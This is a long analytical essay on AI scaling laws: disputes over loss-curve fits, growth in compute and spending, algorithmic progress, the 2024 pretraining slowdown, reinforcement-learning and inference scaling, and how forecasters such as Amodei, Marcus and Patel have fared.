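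When Barkeshli and colleagues refitted the losses of six Pythia models from Michaud and colleagues' study, including a floor nearly doubled the exponent. With the larger exponent, the quanta theory would predict a slope somewhat closer to the one measured from the groups of tokens, but only because the fit to the losses changed.

They also criticised the Chinchilla formula for using one data exponent for models of every size. Fitting a separate curve for each size cut the squared error to about a sixth, though adding adjustable constants always improves a fit. In a fairer test, on runs not used for fitting, a small neural network trained to predict the loss had about half the formula's squared error. The warning about fitting artefacts in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* is based on this work. Barkeshli and colleagues also suggest in one remark that the power law for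 size might disappear if researchers found the best possible training method for each model size. Small models often fail because training doesn't find a good solution, even when one exists.

OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss from runs with a ten-thousandth of the compute, which it could not have done if the power law were purely an artefact. But the fitted exponents change with the range of runs included, so matching one of them to the second decimal place is only weak evidence for a theory.

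### Beyond small models

Most direct tests used models far smaller than today's. Sharma and Kaplan's language model had 117 million parameters. Michaud and colleagues looked for quanta in one with 19 million, and Barkeshli and colleagues' transformers had two or four layers. Liu and Gore used Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters, but they were fitting results from models that others had already trained. A prediction registered before a large training run, like Marin's, would be a much better test, but none of these theories has been tested that way yet.

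None of these theories predicts the floor for ordinary text, or the constants that determine how large a model a lab should build. Liu and Gore regard the constants as the next problem to solve. No one can yet calculate where the curve for language will end, either. In the manifold theory, that depends on the intrinsic dimension, and measurements of it have ranged from about 7 within a single passage to more than 90 across many passages.

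The theories also explain average loss much better than they explain particular abilities. Michaud and colleagues suggested that researchers could forecast a new ability by estimating how often it would help to predict the training text. They didn't try this, and their method of finding skills took so much computation that they applied it only to the smallest model they had.

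## If each gain costs more than the last, why has progress been steady?

Whatever causes the power law, each improvement takes more resources than the one before. In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord described the laws as "poor but predictable scaling" and asked why they had so impressed people such as Amodei.

Kaplan and colleagues' exponent for compute is 0.050, or one twentieth, so halving the loss takes 2^20 times the compute, or about a million times as much. Even cutting the loss by a tenth takes about eight times the compute. Ord pointed out that computer scientists rarely see powers above three in methods they consider practical, and this is a power of 20.

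The figure of a million comes from a fit with no floor, which lets the loss fall toward zero. In the corrected Chinchilla formula, the floor makes up 1.82 of Chinchilla's loss of 1.97, so no amount of compute can halve the total. Halving the distance to the floor takes about seven times the parameters and seven times the tokens, or roughly 50 times the compute. That is still a large increase, but it is a fairer measure of the compute needed for what a model still has to learn.

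By Ord's figures, OpenAI used about 70 times as much compute for GPT-3 as for GPT-2, and about 70 times as much again for GPT-4. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* reports that the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found the same pattern in research budgets, where progress had sped up but each unit of it had cost more than the last.

Ord's own answer was that usefulness might grow much faster than the loss falls. One reason to think so is that halving a small rate of independent errors roughly doubles the length of task that a model has an even chance of finishing. In his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei gave a hypothetical example in which a model that cost $1 million to train solves 20 per cent of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40 per cent and a $100 million model 60 per cent. The last 20 points cost ten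 times as much as the 20 before them, but an employer who pays many programmers might still find them cheap.

Ord added that early models cost so little that a large company could raise its spending thousands of times over, and that the eventual prize might be more than half of all human labour. This explains why a company would spend the money, but it doesn't show that customers will pay enough to cover the cost.

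### Growth in compute and spending

With returns like these, progress can look steady from year to year only if the inputs grow exponentially. At an exponent of 0.050, multiplying compute by five each year lowers the loss by about 8 per cent a year. A lab that instead added the same amount of compute each year would lower its loss by 3.4 per cent in the second year and by 0.5 per cent in the eleventh.

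So far the inputs have grown exponentially. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, gives these rates:

| Quantity | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Compute used to train leading language models, since 2020 | 5 times |
| Cost of training them | 3.5 times |
| Total computing capacity of AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5 times |
| Chip performance per dollar, since 2023 | 1.49 times |

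Multiplying 3.5 for spending by 1.49 for better chips gives 5.2, so the two together roughly account for the growth in training compute, and spending contributed most of it. With better chips alone, labs would have needed four years to achieve the increase they have achieved every year.

Progress has been less steady than the growth in compute. Epoch's trend of 14 points a year began when OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, and models not trained to reason have gained only 6 points a year. METR's time horizon doubled about every 4.7 months, faster than pretraining can easily explain. If errors on a task fell in proportion to the loss above its floor, doubling the horizon would take 50 times the compute, or more than two years at Epoch's growth rate. Reinforcement learning probably accounts for much of the difference.

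Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations in early 2025 that the cost of producing a given level of capability was falling about fourfold a year, while the amount companies were willing to spend was rising about tenfold. The tenfold figure looks high. A few months earlier, he had forecast that spending would rise from about $1 billion to perhaps $10 billion in 2026, which is closer to threefold a year and to Epoch's figure.

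The fourfold fall was also a guess, though Amodei gave some reasons for it. Labs often find improvements that save a sixth of the compute, sometimes ones that halve it, and very occasionally ones that cut it tenfold. Fifteen months after GPT-4, his company released a model that beat it on almost every benchmark at about a tenth of the price. He wrote that companies put all such savings into training smarter models. He was arguing for limits on chip exports to China, and his case depended on efficient labs still wanting more chips, but the growth in spending since then supports his claim.

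### How much comes from better methods?

Researchers express algorithmic progress as a multiplier. If a new method reaches the same loss as an old one with a third of the compute, the gain is threefold. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho and colleagues analysed 230 models and estimated that these gains compounded to a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023, doubling every eight months.

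In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find the sources of the 22,000-fold gain. They removed improvements from a small modern transformer one at a time and found that most had given less than a twofold gain. All the changes they tested, including the switch from LSTMs (the networks that dominated language modelling before transformers), gave a combined gain of only 7.9-fold. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap.

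The larger gains appeared when the team compared models of different sizes. To reach a fairly high loss, an LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a transformer, and to reach a lower one it needed 29 times as much. The gain grows like this when a new design makes the curve steeper as well as lower. If the loss above the floor falls as 1/C^a for the old design and as 1/C^b for the new one, with b larger than a, then matching the new design at compute C takes the old one compute proportional to C^(b/a). The gain therefore grows as C^(b/a − 1). For example, with exponents of 0.08 and 0.10, the gain would increase tenfold whenever compute increased 10,000-fold.

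Extending the curves to the compute of notable models in 2023 gave a total gain of 3,360 times. The change from LSTMs to early transformers contributed a factor of 352, and Chinchilla's correction to the 2020 recipe contributed a factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, those two changes account for 88 per cent of the total.

If this is right, much of what looked like a steady flow of new ideas came from running the transformer, invented in 2017, with more and more compute. Ord would also be wrong to say that better methods only lower the curve by a constant factor. Small labs gained far less than large ones. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a decade of progress in methods gave perhaps a 20-fold gain at 10^16 operations, less than the 32-fold gain Moore's law would give over the same period.

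The estimate depends on a very long extrapolation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* objected that the largest LSTM had about 20 million parameters and that the team extended its curve to roughly 100,000 times more compute. Few researchers have studied how to scale up LSTMs, so better tuning might also narrow the gap.

In September 2026, Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a technology podcast, and his co-author Han published *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, a test of the improvements in training text that Gundlach and colleagues had left out. They combined model designs from 2019 to 2025 with text collections from the same years, trained small models with each combination, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. With 10^19 operations, better text gave a 12-fold gain and better designs a 3.7-fold gain. They suspect that careful selection of text matters less for large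 models, which have room to learn from nearly everything. They also think many new designs were valuable mainly because they stopped very large training runs from breaking down, which a test on small models can't measure.

Epoch AI's best guess is that all improvements in methods and data, including those made after pretraining, add up to a tenfold gain each year, with a likely range of 2 to 50 times. Compute would be a much larger cause of progress than methods and data at the low end of that range, and a much smaller one at the high end.

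### What if AI does the research?

Some people expect AI to take over AI research and set off what they call a software intelligence explosion. Better methods would produce AIs that are better at research, and these would find still better methods, without any new chips. In the usual model, the outcome depends on a number r, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. If r is above one, doubling the research effort more than doubles the efficiency. The same chips can then do more than twice as much research, so progress accelerates. If r is below one, progress slows down. Some published estimates of r are above one and others are below it.

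Those estimates use efficiency gains from years in which compute was growing quickly. An invention might improve efficiency by a factor of only 1.1 when researchers discover it, but by a factor of 4 after companies have increased training compute a thousandfold. With a fixed stock of chips, companies would not get the larger gain.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts that this makes an explosion less likely, but only slightly. He guesses that companies compare each new model with methods at most about a year old, so compute has had little time to grow and inflate the measured gain. In his example, a company trains a model in 2026 with 3 × 10^25 operations. Its 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 to match that model, so the gain is 3.3. If the company instead used its 2026 methods with only its 2025 compute of 10^25 operations,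 it would get a smaller model. The 2025 methods would have needed 2.5 × 10^25 operations to match that one, so the gain at fixed compute is 2.5.

Davidson made up all these numbers and asked companies to publish the real ones, but the correction could matter even in his example. On a logarithmic scale, a gain of 2.5 is about a quarter smaller than a gain of 3.3, which would reduce an r of 1.2 to 0.9. Estimates of r are so close to one that a correction of this size could determine whether r is above or below it.

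Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* found a larger effect over a longer period. Using an earlier version of the MIT paper, which had higher totals, it calculated that efficiency doubled about every 7 months as compute grew, but would have doubled only every 13 months if compute had stayed at 10^18 operations. Almost all of that slower progress came from the transformer. It also notes that the past may be a poor guide to future progress in either direction, because today's much larger computers may let researchers discover methods that nobody could have noticed on small ones.

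In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam estimated that the feedback would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. METR's study of Anthropic is the best evidence that AI is already speeding up research, but Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* reports that some sceptics attributed the speedup to the company's rapidly growing spending on compute. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute, but labs also use a lot of compute for experiments, so the sceptics may still be partly right.

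### Did investors make the trend come true?

Spending grew so fast partly because people had seen the scaling curves. A company could show investors a curve that had held over many tenfold increases in compute, raise money for the next one, train the model and add another point to the curve. If investors had doubted the curve, labs would have had less compute and progress would have been slower, which would have seemed to confirm the doubts.

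Investment explains why compute grew, but not why the loss kept falling as predicted. Investors could pay to train GPT-4, but they couldn't make its loss match OpenAI's prediction. Their money did help in one way. A lab that expects its results to fit a trend, and can afford to keep retuning its runs as Baidu's team did, is more likely to get results that fit.

The chip industry had a similar experience with Moore's law. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted in 1965 that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling every year, and in 1975 he changed this to every two years. By the 1990s the industry was using the prediction as a target, and it published roadmaps setting out what each new generation of chips would need and when, so that equipment makers and chip designers could prepare for the same date.

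Wright's law relates falling costs to total production rather than to time. In 1936 the engineer Wright plotted the cost of aeroplanes against the total number built and got a straight line on logarithmic axes, which means that each doubling of that total cut the cost by the same percentage. Solar panels have followed a similar line for decades. The economist Kenneth Arrow later attributed such improvements to new equipment, which would make cumulative investment the cause. *Learning by doing*, a 2026 post by transhumanist_atom_understander on the forum LessWrong, notes that these explanations give different predictions only when production or investment falters. While both grow at a steady rate, a graph of cost against time looks as straight as one against production.

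The compute used to train AI models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so a trend in capability may fit time and compute equally well. If spending slowed, we would see which one the trend follows.

Wright's law describes how making more of a product, such as solar panels, lowers the cost of the next identical unit. A scaling law describes how much more compute it takes to train a better model, and no scaling law predicts that training a hundred models of Chinchilla's size would lower the loss of the next one. The closer counterpart to Wright's law is the falling cost of a fixed level of capability, which comes from better methods and chips. Moore's law was also more favorable to buyers than a scaling law is, since it gave them more transistors each year for the same money.

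### Money, chips, power and text

Nobody can keep increasing spending at the recent rate for long. If a training run cost $1 billion in late 2024, growth of 3.5 times a year would bring the cost to $1.8 trillion by late 2030. The analyst firm TrendForce forecasts that nine of the largest American and Chinese cloud companies will spend a combined $957 billion on all their capital projects in 2026 (Telecompaper, *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*).

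Investors are still willing to pay. TrendForce expects the nine cloud companies to spend over $1.5 trillion in 2027. It has raised its growth forecast from 50 to 60 per cent, though that is still well below the 106 per cent growth in 2026. On 19 November 2026, Anthropic sold about $81 billion of shares in the largest initial public offering on record, as the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, but the nine companies spend about that much in only a month.

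Some of the money is now borrowed. The rating agency Moody's estimates that five large American cloud companies and CoreWeave, a smaller firm that specialises in AI, took in $644 billion of cash after dividends in the year to June, and that their capital spending should exceed $800 billion in 2026 (Key4biz, *Big Tech, la corsa all’AI vale oltre 1.000 miliardi nel 2027*). Moody's thinks most of them can borrow more, but warns that higher borrowing costs could eventually hold spending back.

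The supply of chips sets another limit. Training compute has been growing fivefold a year while the capacity of the chips sold has grown 2.5-fold, so the largest runs take up about twice as much of the world's supply each year. At that rate, the largest run would go from using 1 per cent of the supply to needing all of it in less than seven years. The leading labs still have some room to grow faster than the supply because they use only part of the world's AI chips, as Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* points out. Once they use most of them, their growth will depend on how fast the industry can make more.

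Memory is already in short supply. Key4biz reports that customers have booked nearly all the memory for AI systems for 2027 and 2028. The market researcher IDC estimates that AI orders and supply agreements take about half of all memory capacity, according to Android Authority's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027*. The shortage shows how strong demand is, but AI companies can't keep growing by outbidding phone makers, because their share of the supply, already about half, can only double.

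Electricity and time are limits too. A grid connection can take years in northern Virginia and up to ten years in parts of Europe, so some American projects are building their own power stations. Longer training runs have provided about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. The length of the leading runs has grown about 1.4-fold a year, but Epoch AI's *Longest training run* estimates that runs longer than about nine months aren't worthwhile, and that labs will reach this limit around 2027. Labs would then need more chips to keep compute growing as fast.

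Text may run short at about the same time. xAI's Grok 4 had the largest training run for which Epoch AI lists a figure, about 5 × 10^26 operations. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a run of that size would use about 40 trillion tokens. Epoch estimates, according to Longterm Wiki, that the world has around 300 trillion tokens of good public text. If compute grows fivefold a year and tokens grow as its square root, a lab would need all of that text about two and a half years after Grok 4's release in July 2025. Training on the text four times would delay this by less than two years. Labs that train small models on extra text to save on running costs would run out sooner. Labs also train on text written by other models, but Patel and Han did not test how far that can replace new human writing.

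## Did scaling stop in 2024?

Shortages of money, chips and text may slow pretraining in the next few years, but in November 2024 many people thought it had already stalled. Within a few days of each other, The Information, Reuters and Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all run into trouble with their next large models. OpenAI employees reportedly found that the company's new model, Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3.

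Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and championed scaling there, had left that year to start a company called Safe Superintelligence. He told Reuters that the 2010s had been the age of scaling and that now "everyone is looking for the next thing." In December he told NeurIPS, a large research conference, that pretraining as people knew it would end because there is only one internet. Altman had already answered the reports by posting "there is no wall", and Amodei was telling interviewers that he would bet on the curves continuing, but neither released any measurements.

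They all had a commercial interest in what they said about scaling. A month after the reports, Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor pointed out in *Is AI progress slowing down?* that Sutskever had reason to praise scaling while OpenAI was raising money, and to play it down once he needed investors to believe that a start-up with much less capital could compete. They also thought companies found it easier to admit problems now that OpenAI had o1, its first reasoning model, because they could say they were switching to a new method.

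OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025. It charged 30 times as much for each token of input as it did for GPT-4o, its standard model, and withdrew GPT-4.5 from outside developers within five months. The company's own announcement compared it with GPT-4o and with o3-mini, a small reasoning model:

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% |
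| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% |
| Software engineering (SWE-bench Verified) | 30.7% | 38.0% | 61.0% |
| Knowledge in many languages (MMMLU) | 81.5% | 85.1% | 81.1% |

GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on every test, but a far cheaper model could give better results in mathematics or coding. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told the newsletter Transformer that he believed OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet, and that this was "a big disaster" for OpenAI.

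### Did the curve fail, or the business case?

The loss may have stopped following the scaling law. Or it may have fallen as predicted without making the models more useful. Or the larger models may have been more useful, but companies could get bigger improvements elsewhere for the same money.

The best evidence about the loss is *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published in late 2026. It gives the losses of OpenAI's base models (models that have only been pretrained) on a held-out sample of the company's own code. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz read the other points off the graph and found little change between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. The exception was GPT-4.5, which had about the same loss as GPT-5.5, a 2026 model.

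When OpenAI trained a much larger model, GPT-4.5, its loss fell. OpenAI has published no forecast for GPT-4.5, so we can't tell whether the loss landed exactly on the curve. But the team trusted held-out loss more than benchmarks, according to Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5*, so it would have noticed a large miss. Outside estimates put GPT-4.5's training compute at roughly ten times GPT-4's. GPT-4 had used about 70 times as much as GPT-3, so people should have expected a smaller improvement from GPT-4.5.

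The table is evidence that a lower loss was still useful, since the newer model solved four times as many competition problems as its predecessor. But the improvement wasn't large enough to justify the model's price.

The evidence therefore favours the explanation that companies found cheaper ways to improve their models than larger pretraining runs. GPT-5, released in August 2025, was better than GPT-4.5 despite using less pretraining compute by Epoch AI's estimate. Chips were also scarce. The usual hundredfold step between GPT generations would have required about 10^27 operations. One estimate is that OpenAI had around 500,000 chips at the start of 2025 and that such a run would probably have tied up about half of them for three months, when the company also needed them for customers and experiments.

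### Learning from right answers

The cheaper gains came first from reinforcement learning. Microsoft AI (2026) says that pretraining gives its model broad knowledge but doesn't determine how the model should behave, solve long problems or use compute while answering. To teach these things, a lab gives the model problems whose answers a program can check. The model makes many attempts at each one, the program marks them, and training makes the tokens in the successful attempts more probable.

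When OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, it published two graphs of the model's AIME score, one against the compute used for reinforcement learning and the other against the compute used for answering. On both, the score rose by roughly the same amount each time compute was multiplied by the same factor. Narayanan and colleagues complained that OpenAI had left the numbers off the compute axis.

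Toby Ord compared the two slopes in an October 2025 essay, "How Well Does RL Scale?". A hundredfold increase in inference compute had raised the score from about 20 to 80 per cent, while the same increase in reinforcement learning had raised it only from about 33 to 66. By his estimate, matching the gain from 100 times the inference compute would take 10,000 times the reinforcement learning. Other researchers had estimated that matching 100 times the pretraining takes about 1,000 times the inference compute. Ord combined these figures and concluded that reinforcement learning would have to grow a millionfold to provide a gain like that between successive GPT generations.

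One reason is that the model learns little from each attempt. In pretraining, every token provides a correction. In reinforcement learning, the model may write tens of thousands of tokens and receive only a signal of whether the answer was right, which is at most one bit of information. If it succeeds once in a hundred attempts, the average is about 0.08 bits per attempt. Ord estimated in another essay that moving from pretraining to reinforcement learning reduces the information a model can learn per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to a million.

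His comparison of slopes depends heavily on one company's graphs of results on one mathematics test. Bits also differ in value, since learning that a proof works may be more useful than learning which of two synonyms an author preferred. But the inefficiency is real, and it helps explain why labs turned to reinforcement learning only after pretraining had produced models that sometimes solved hard problems.

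"The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs" (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, October 2025) measured the curve more carefully, using over 400,000 hours of processor time. The team fitted the share of held-out problems that a model solved with

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B),

where C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, R₀ is the score at the start, A is the ceiling, M is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets the steepness. On a logarithmic axis this is an S-shaped curve. Take a model that starts at 20 per cent with a ceiling of 60 and B equal to one. It scores 40 per cent when C equals M, 56 per cent with ten times as much compute and 59.6 per cent with a hundred times as much.

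A score that cannot pass 100 per cent has to flatten eventually, but the team found that the ceiling could be well below 100 and depended on the training method. Many changes of method only made the model approach the same ceiling faster, but some raised it, and so did starting from a larger model. The team also fitted a curve to the early part of a run of 100,000 processor-hours and used it to predict the rest accurately. The results of reinforcement learning can therefore be forecast, though the equation differs from the one for pretraining and the limit may arrive much sooner.

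### Paying for longer answers

Reasoning models also use more compute on each question, because they write out intermediate steps, try different approaches and check their work before answering. A simpler way to use more compute at inference is to make many separate attempts. If each attempt has an independent chance p of being right, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right is 1 − (1 − p)^k. When p is 10 per cent, that chance is 65 per cent with ten attempts and more than 99 per cent with fifty.

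This helps only if something can pick out the right attempt. Suppose a set of tests passes every correct program but also one wrong program in twenty. If the model is right a tenth of the time and submits the first program that passes, its success rate can't exceed 69 per cent, however many attempts it makes. Narayanan and colleagues found that, with a slightly imperfect checker, performance on some realistic coding tasks peaked at about ten attempts and then fell. The later attempts go mostly to problems the model can't solve, where a program that passes is more likely to be wrong.

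Some people expected the gains from inference compute to vary by subject. Early results for o1 fitted that view, with large improvements in mathematics and physics, smaller ones in biology and almost none in English.

At first, companies could scale up reinforcement learning with little extra compute because they had used so little of it. If it takes 1 per cent as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase adds about 9 per cent to the total. Once the two use equal compute, another tenfold increase makes the total five and a half times as large. Epoch AI's researchers warned in 2025 that spending on later stages of training such as reinforcement learning could not keep growing at its current rate for much more than a year, according to Transformer. Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's chief research officer, wrote that pretraining wasn't dead but "waiting for reasoning to catch up".

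### Pretraining improves again

Mowshowitz reads the graph as showing that OpenAI's base models began to improve again with GPT-5.3. Pachocki reports that recent losses are below 0.8, and that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics. The fall from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 is nearly twice the fall from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. He attributes the acceleration in 2026 mostly to long-term investment in research and compute, and less to AI doing some of the research.

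Anthropic also trained a larger model, Claude Mythos. A draft announcement that leaked in March 2026 described it as bigger than the company's Opus models and very expensive to run. Like OpenAI, Microsoft published a loss for its base model, MAI-2. It was 0.819 on the same test, close to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

None of these companies has published enough to show how much of the improvement came from compute. Better data and methods also lower the loss, so a fall from 0.91 to 0.76 could happen with very little scaling. The long flat stretch before it may be partly an artefact. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens, and if the graph doesn't correct for this, some of the improvement may not show. Ord suspected that the shape of the graph came from the measurement. Mowshowitz doubted this but couldn't rule it out, since OpenAI had tested the models on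 only a small amount of text.

### Has the claim changed to fit the facts?

In his 2026 essay "The Adolescence of Technology", Amodei wrote that people become convinced every few months that AI is hitting a wall, but that there has been "a smooth, unyielding increase" in its abilities throughout. Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, replied in his notes on the essay that this treats scaling laws as uneven over short periods but smooth overall. He compared it to the way people have reinterpreted Moore's law so that it still holds.

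Lockwood has a point, because the meaning of "scaling law" has broadened. In 2020 it meant a relation between the loss and parameters, data and pretraining compute. After 2024 people also used the term for curves relating test scores to the amount of reinforcement learning or the length of an answer. These are new regularities with shorter track records, and o1's success is not evidence for Kaplan's equation. The claim that scaling has continued is very hard to refute if "scaling" can mean spending more on whatever currently works.

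Amodei says his view has not changed since 2017. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, reports that Amodei still lists the same seven things that matter, including compute, data, length of training and an objective that can scale. Mowshowitz didn't think Amodei was misrepresenting his earlier view. Reinforcement learning fits the list because the list never mentioned predicting text, but so would almost any other method that uses a lot of compute.

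A fair test requires defining failure in advance. The scaling law for loss would fail if a well-tuned run missed a registered forecast by clearly more than chance, no training fault explained the miss, and a second team got the same result. Nobody has published such a case for a large run, though companies could have kept one quiet. The claim that more pretraining makes models more useful would fail if a model trained with ten times the compute and similar methods showed no improvement across a broad set of tests. GPT-4.5 came closest to such a failure, but it did improve.

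Amodei's claim of smooth progress would have been wrong if the best models had stopped improving for a year while spending on compute kept growing. That didn't happen. Epoch AI's index rose faster after September 2024, and OODA Loop's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) reports that scores on SWE-bench Verified rose from 60 per cent to nearly 100 in a single year. But these gains came from pretraining, reinforcement learning and better methods together. The strong version of the scaling hypothesis from 2020, that labs would make progress mainly by making pretraining runs bigger, proved wrong.

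### The doubters' record

Narayanan and colleagues forecast well in December 2024, when they called it premature to declare model scaling dead and expected quick but uneven progress from reasoning models. But they were too pessimistic in comparing the new reinforcement learning to that of a decade earlier, which mastered Atari games and then failed to spread much further. In July 2026, Narayanan told a research conference that AI was advancing very rapidly in software engineering and AI research (AI as Normal Technology, *What will be left for us to work on?*, 2026). He still expected the effects on society to come more gradually.

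Sara Hooker, a computer scientist who ran the research lab of the AI company Cohere, argued in an essay called "On the Slow Death of Scaling" that better training was letting small models catch up with large ones. News Anyway's *Are We Approaching Peak AI* (2026) gives the example of Llama 3 8B, which has less than a twentieth of Falcon 180B's parameters but outscored it a year after Falcon's release. Llama had trained on about four times as much text, but the corrected Chinchilla formula would still predict a slightly higher loss for it (2.02 against 1.93), so its better scores must owe a lot to things the formula leaves out, such as better data. Hooker was right that parameter counts are a poor way to compare models of different ages, but size still matters a great deal among models from one company at one time. In October, Willison (2026) quoted an explanation of OpenAI's range of models,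 apparently by someone at the company, that attributed much of the variation in performance to size.

Gary Marcus has been less careful about what counts as evidence. His essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* came out in March 2022, a year before GPT-4. In March 2026, his *Expensive new evidence that scaling is not all you need* described disappointing models from Meta and xAI as two of the most expensive failed experiments in history. The models show that money isn't enough without good methods, and Marcus was right that labs would need more than pure scaling. But an experiment on scaling has to hold the methods fixed, and Meta's and xAI's rivals were getting better results from large models at the time.

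Yann LeCun said before leaving Meta in 2025 that "we are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs." The word "just" makes this hard to test, since no leading lab now relies on pretraining alone. One of his more specific predictions failed. In 2022 he told Lex Fridman that a model trained only on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, but language models were soon answering such questions correctly. His larger argument is still open. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* points out that a person learns to drive in tens of hours, while Waymo's cars have driven more than 200 million miles. LeCun's new company, AMI Labs, is trying to close that gap with models that learn to predict the consequences of actions. Sutskever also thinks new ideas are needed, though he has changed the dates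 he gives for the age of scaling. Transformer quotes him as saying that it ran from 2020 to 2025 and that most of the 2010s were an "age of research".

The latest doubts come from AI100, a Stanford project that asks a panel of experts to assess the field every five years. In its November 2026 report, the twelve-member panel, which included Hooker, credited scaling with the main advances since 2021 but found that scaling was running into limits on data and compute, which were pushing the field towards reasoning and inference (Smith (2026), *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream*). The limits are real, but the shift the panel describes fits 2025 better than 2026, when OpenAI's pretraining losses were falling again. The panel itself warned that the report would be "out of date by the time you read it" (quoted in Constantin (2026), *Stanford's 100-year AI study says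 scaling is running out of road*).

### How Dwarkesh Patel changed his mind

In December 2023, Patel set out the arguments against his own view in *Will scaling work?*, a debate between a believer and a sceptic (Patel, 2023). The sceptic's main objection was a shortage of data. By a rough extrapolation, training an AI to write a scientific paper would take 10^35 operations and 100,000 times more text than seemed to be available. The sceptic argued that models would therefore have to learn from data they generated themselves, and that nobody had shown reinforcement learning could give a model new abilities.

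The believer replied that reinforcement learning becomes practical once a model is occasionally right. If it succeeds once in a hundred attempts, training can reward that success, and the rate may rise to ten in a hundred and then ninety. Patel gave a 70 per cent chance that scaling, with better methods and hardware, would produce human-level general AI by 2040, and a 30 per cent chance that the sceptic was right.

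He stayed cautious for a long time afterwards. In his February 2026 interview with Amodei, he kept asking why models couldn't learn on the job as people do, and why, if they were really general, they needed training on so many separate tasks. By 15 October he was telling the economist Tyler Cowen that systems matching humans "across all cognitive domains" were a couple of years away, according to Hot Air's *How Soon Will AI Dramatically Change the Economy?* (2026).

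He explained the change in a 13 November essay, "The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development". Earlier in the year he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. Now he thought AI as good as the best human AI researchers was at most a couple of years away and "possibly only a couple of months away" (quoted in Buntz, *As AI bubble talk grows, Dwarkesh Patel predicts recursive self-improvement*). He expected AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030. The speed of progress in mathematics was a major reason.

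Much of this was a sensible response to evidence. In 2023 he had said what evidence would settle the argument about data, and models trained with reinforcement learning then solved problems that had defeated mathematicians. The sceptic's estimate of 10^35 operations was also far too high. The largest training run for which Epoch AI lists a figure used 200 million times fewer.

The inference from mathematics to every field is much less secure. A model can practise mathematics with a reliable reward because a program can check a proof, but no program can check whether a research project was worth doing or a patient got the right advice. Patel also told Cowen about someone at Anthropic who expected AI to beat people at AI research within nine months. When Patel asked why, the person claimed to have inside information he couldn't discuss. In 2023, lab researchers had similarly told Patel they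 were sure that training on self-generated data would work, but couldn't tell him how.

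## Has scaling made intelligence simple to manufacture?

Forecasts like Patel's assume that the leading labs can keep producing better models more or less on demand. If they can, intelligence has become a manufactured product, and getting more of it depends mainly on money and competent engineers.

There is a good case that scaling has made intelligence simple to manufacture. Companies can buy or hire most of what they need: chips, electricity, text and staff. The way a transformer works is public. Hoffmann and colleagues measured the best ratio of parameters to text, and OpenAI forecast GPT-4's loss from training runs that used a ten-thousandth of the compute. Rival companies also keep producing models with similar performance. Microsoft's MAI-2, for example, had nearly the same loss as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the same test. No company is years ahead of the others, as one probably would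 be if every new model depended on a brilliant new idea.

In *Compounding Intelligence*, Qureshi (2024) treated data, compute and better methods as factors of production, as an economist treats land and labour. The most important of these grow at predictable rates, so he concluded that human-level AI had become "a tractable engineering problem". He expected that a graduate student using a university's computers would eventually be able to train such a system.

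### Reactions, logarithms and factories

Amodei compares scaling to a chemical reaction with three ingredients, which are the size of the network, the length of training and the amount of data. If a lab increases them together, the reaction continues. Chemists can explain why hydrogen and oxygen combine two to one, but AI researchers mostly know the ratio for their ingredients without knowing why it works. Amodei acknowledged this on the Lex Fridman Podcast, saying that "nothing but inductive inference" suggested the next two years would be like the last ten.

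Altman wrote in his February 2025 essay *Three Observations* that the intelligence of a model "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it".

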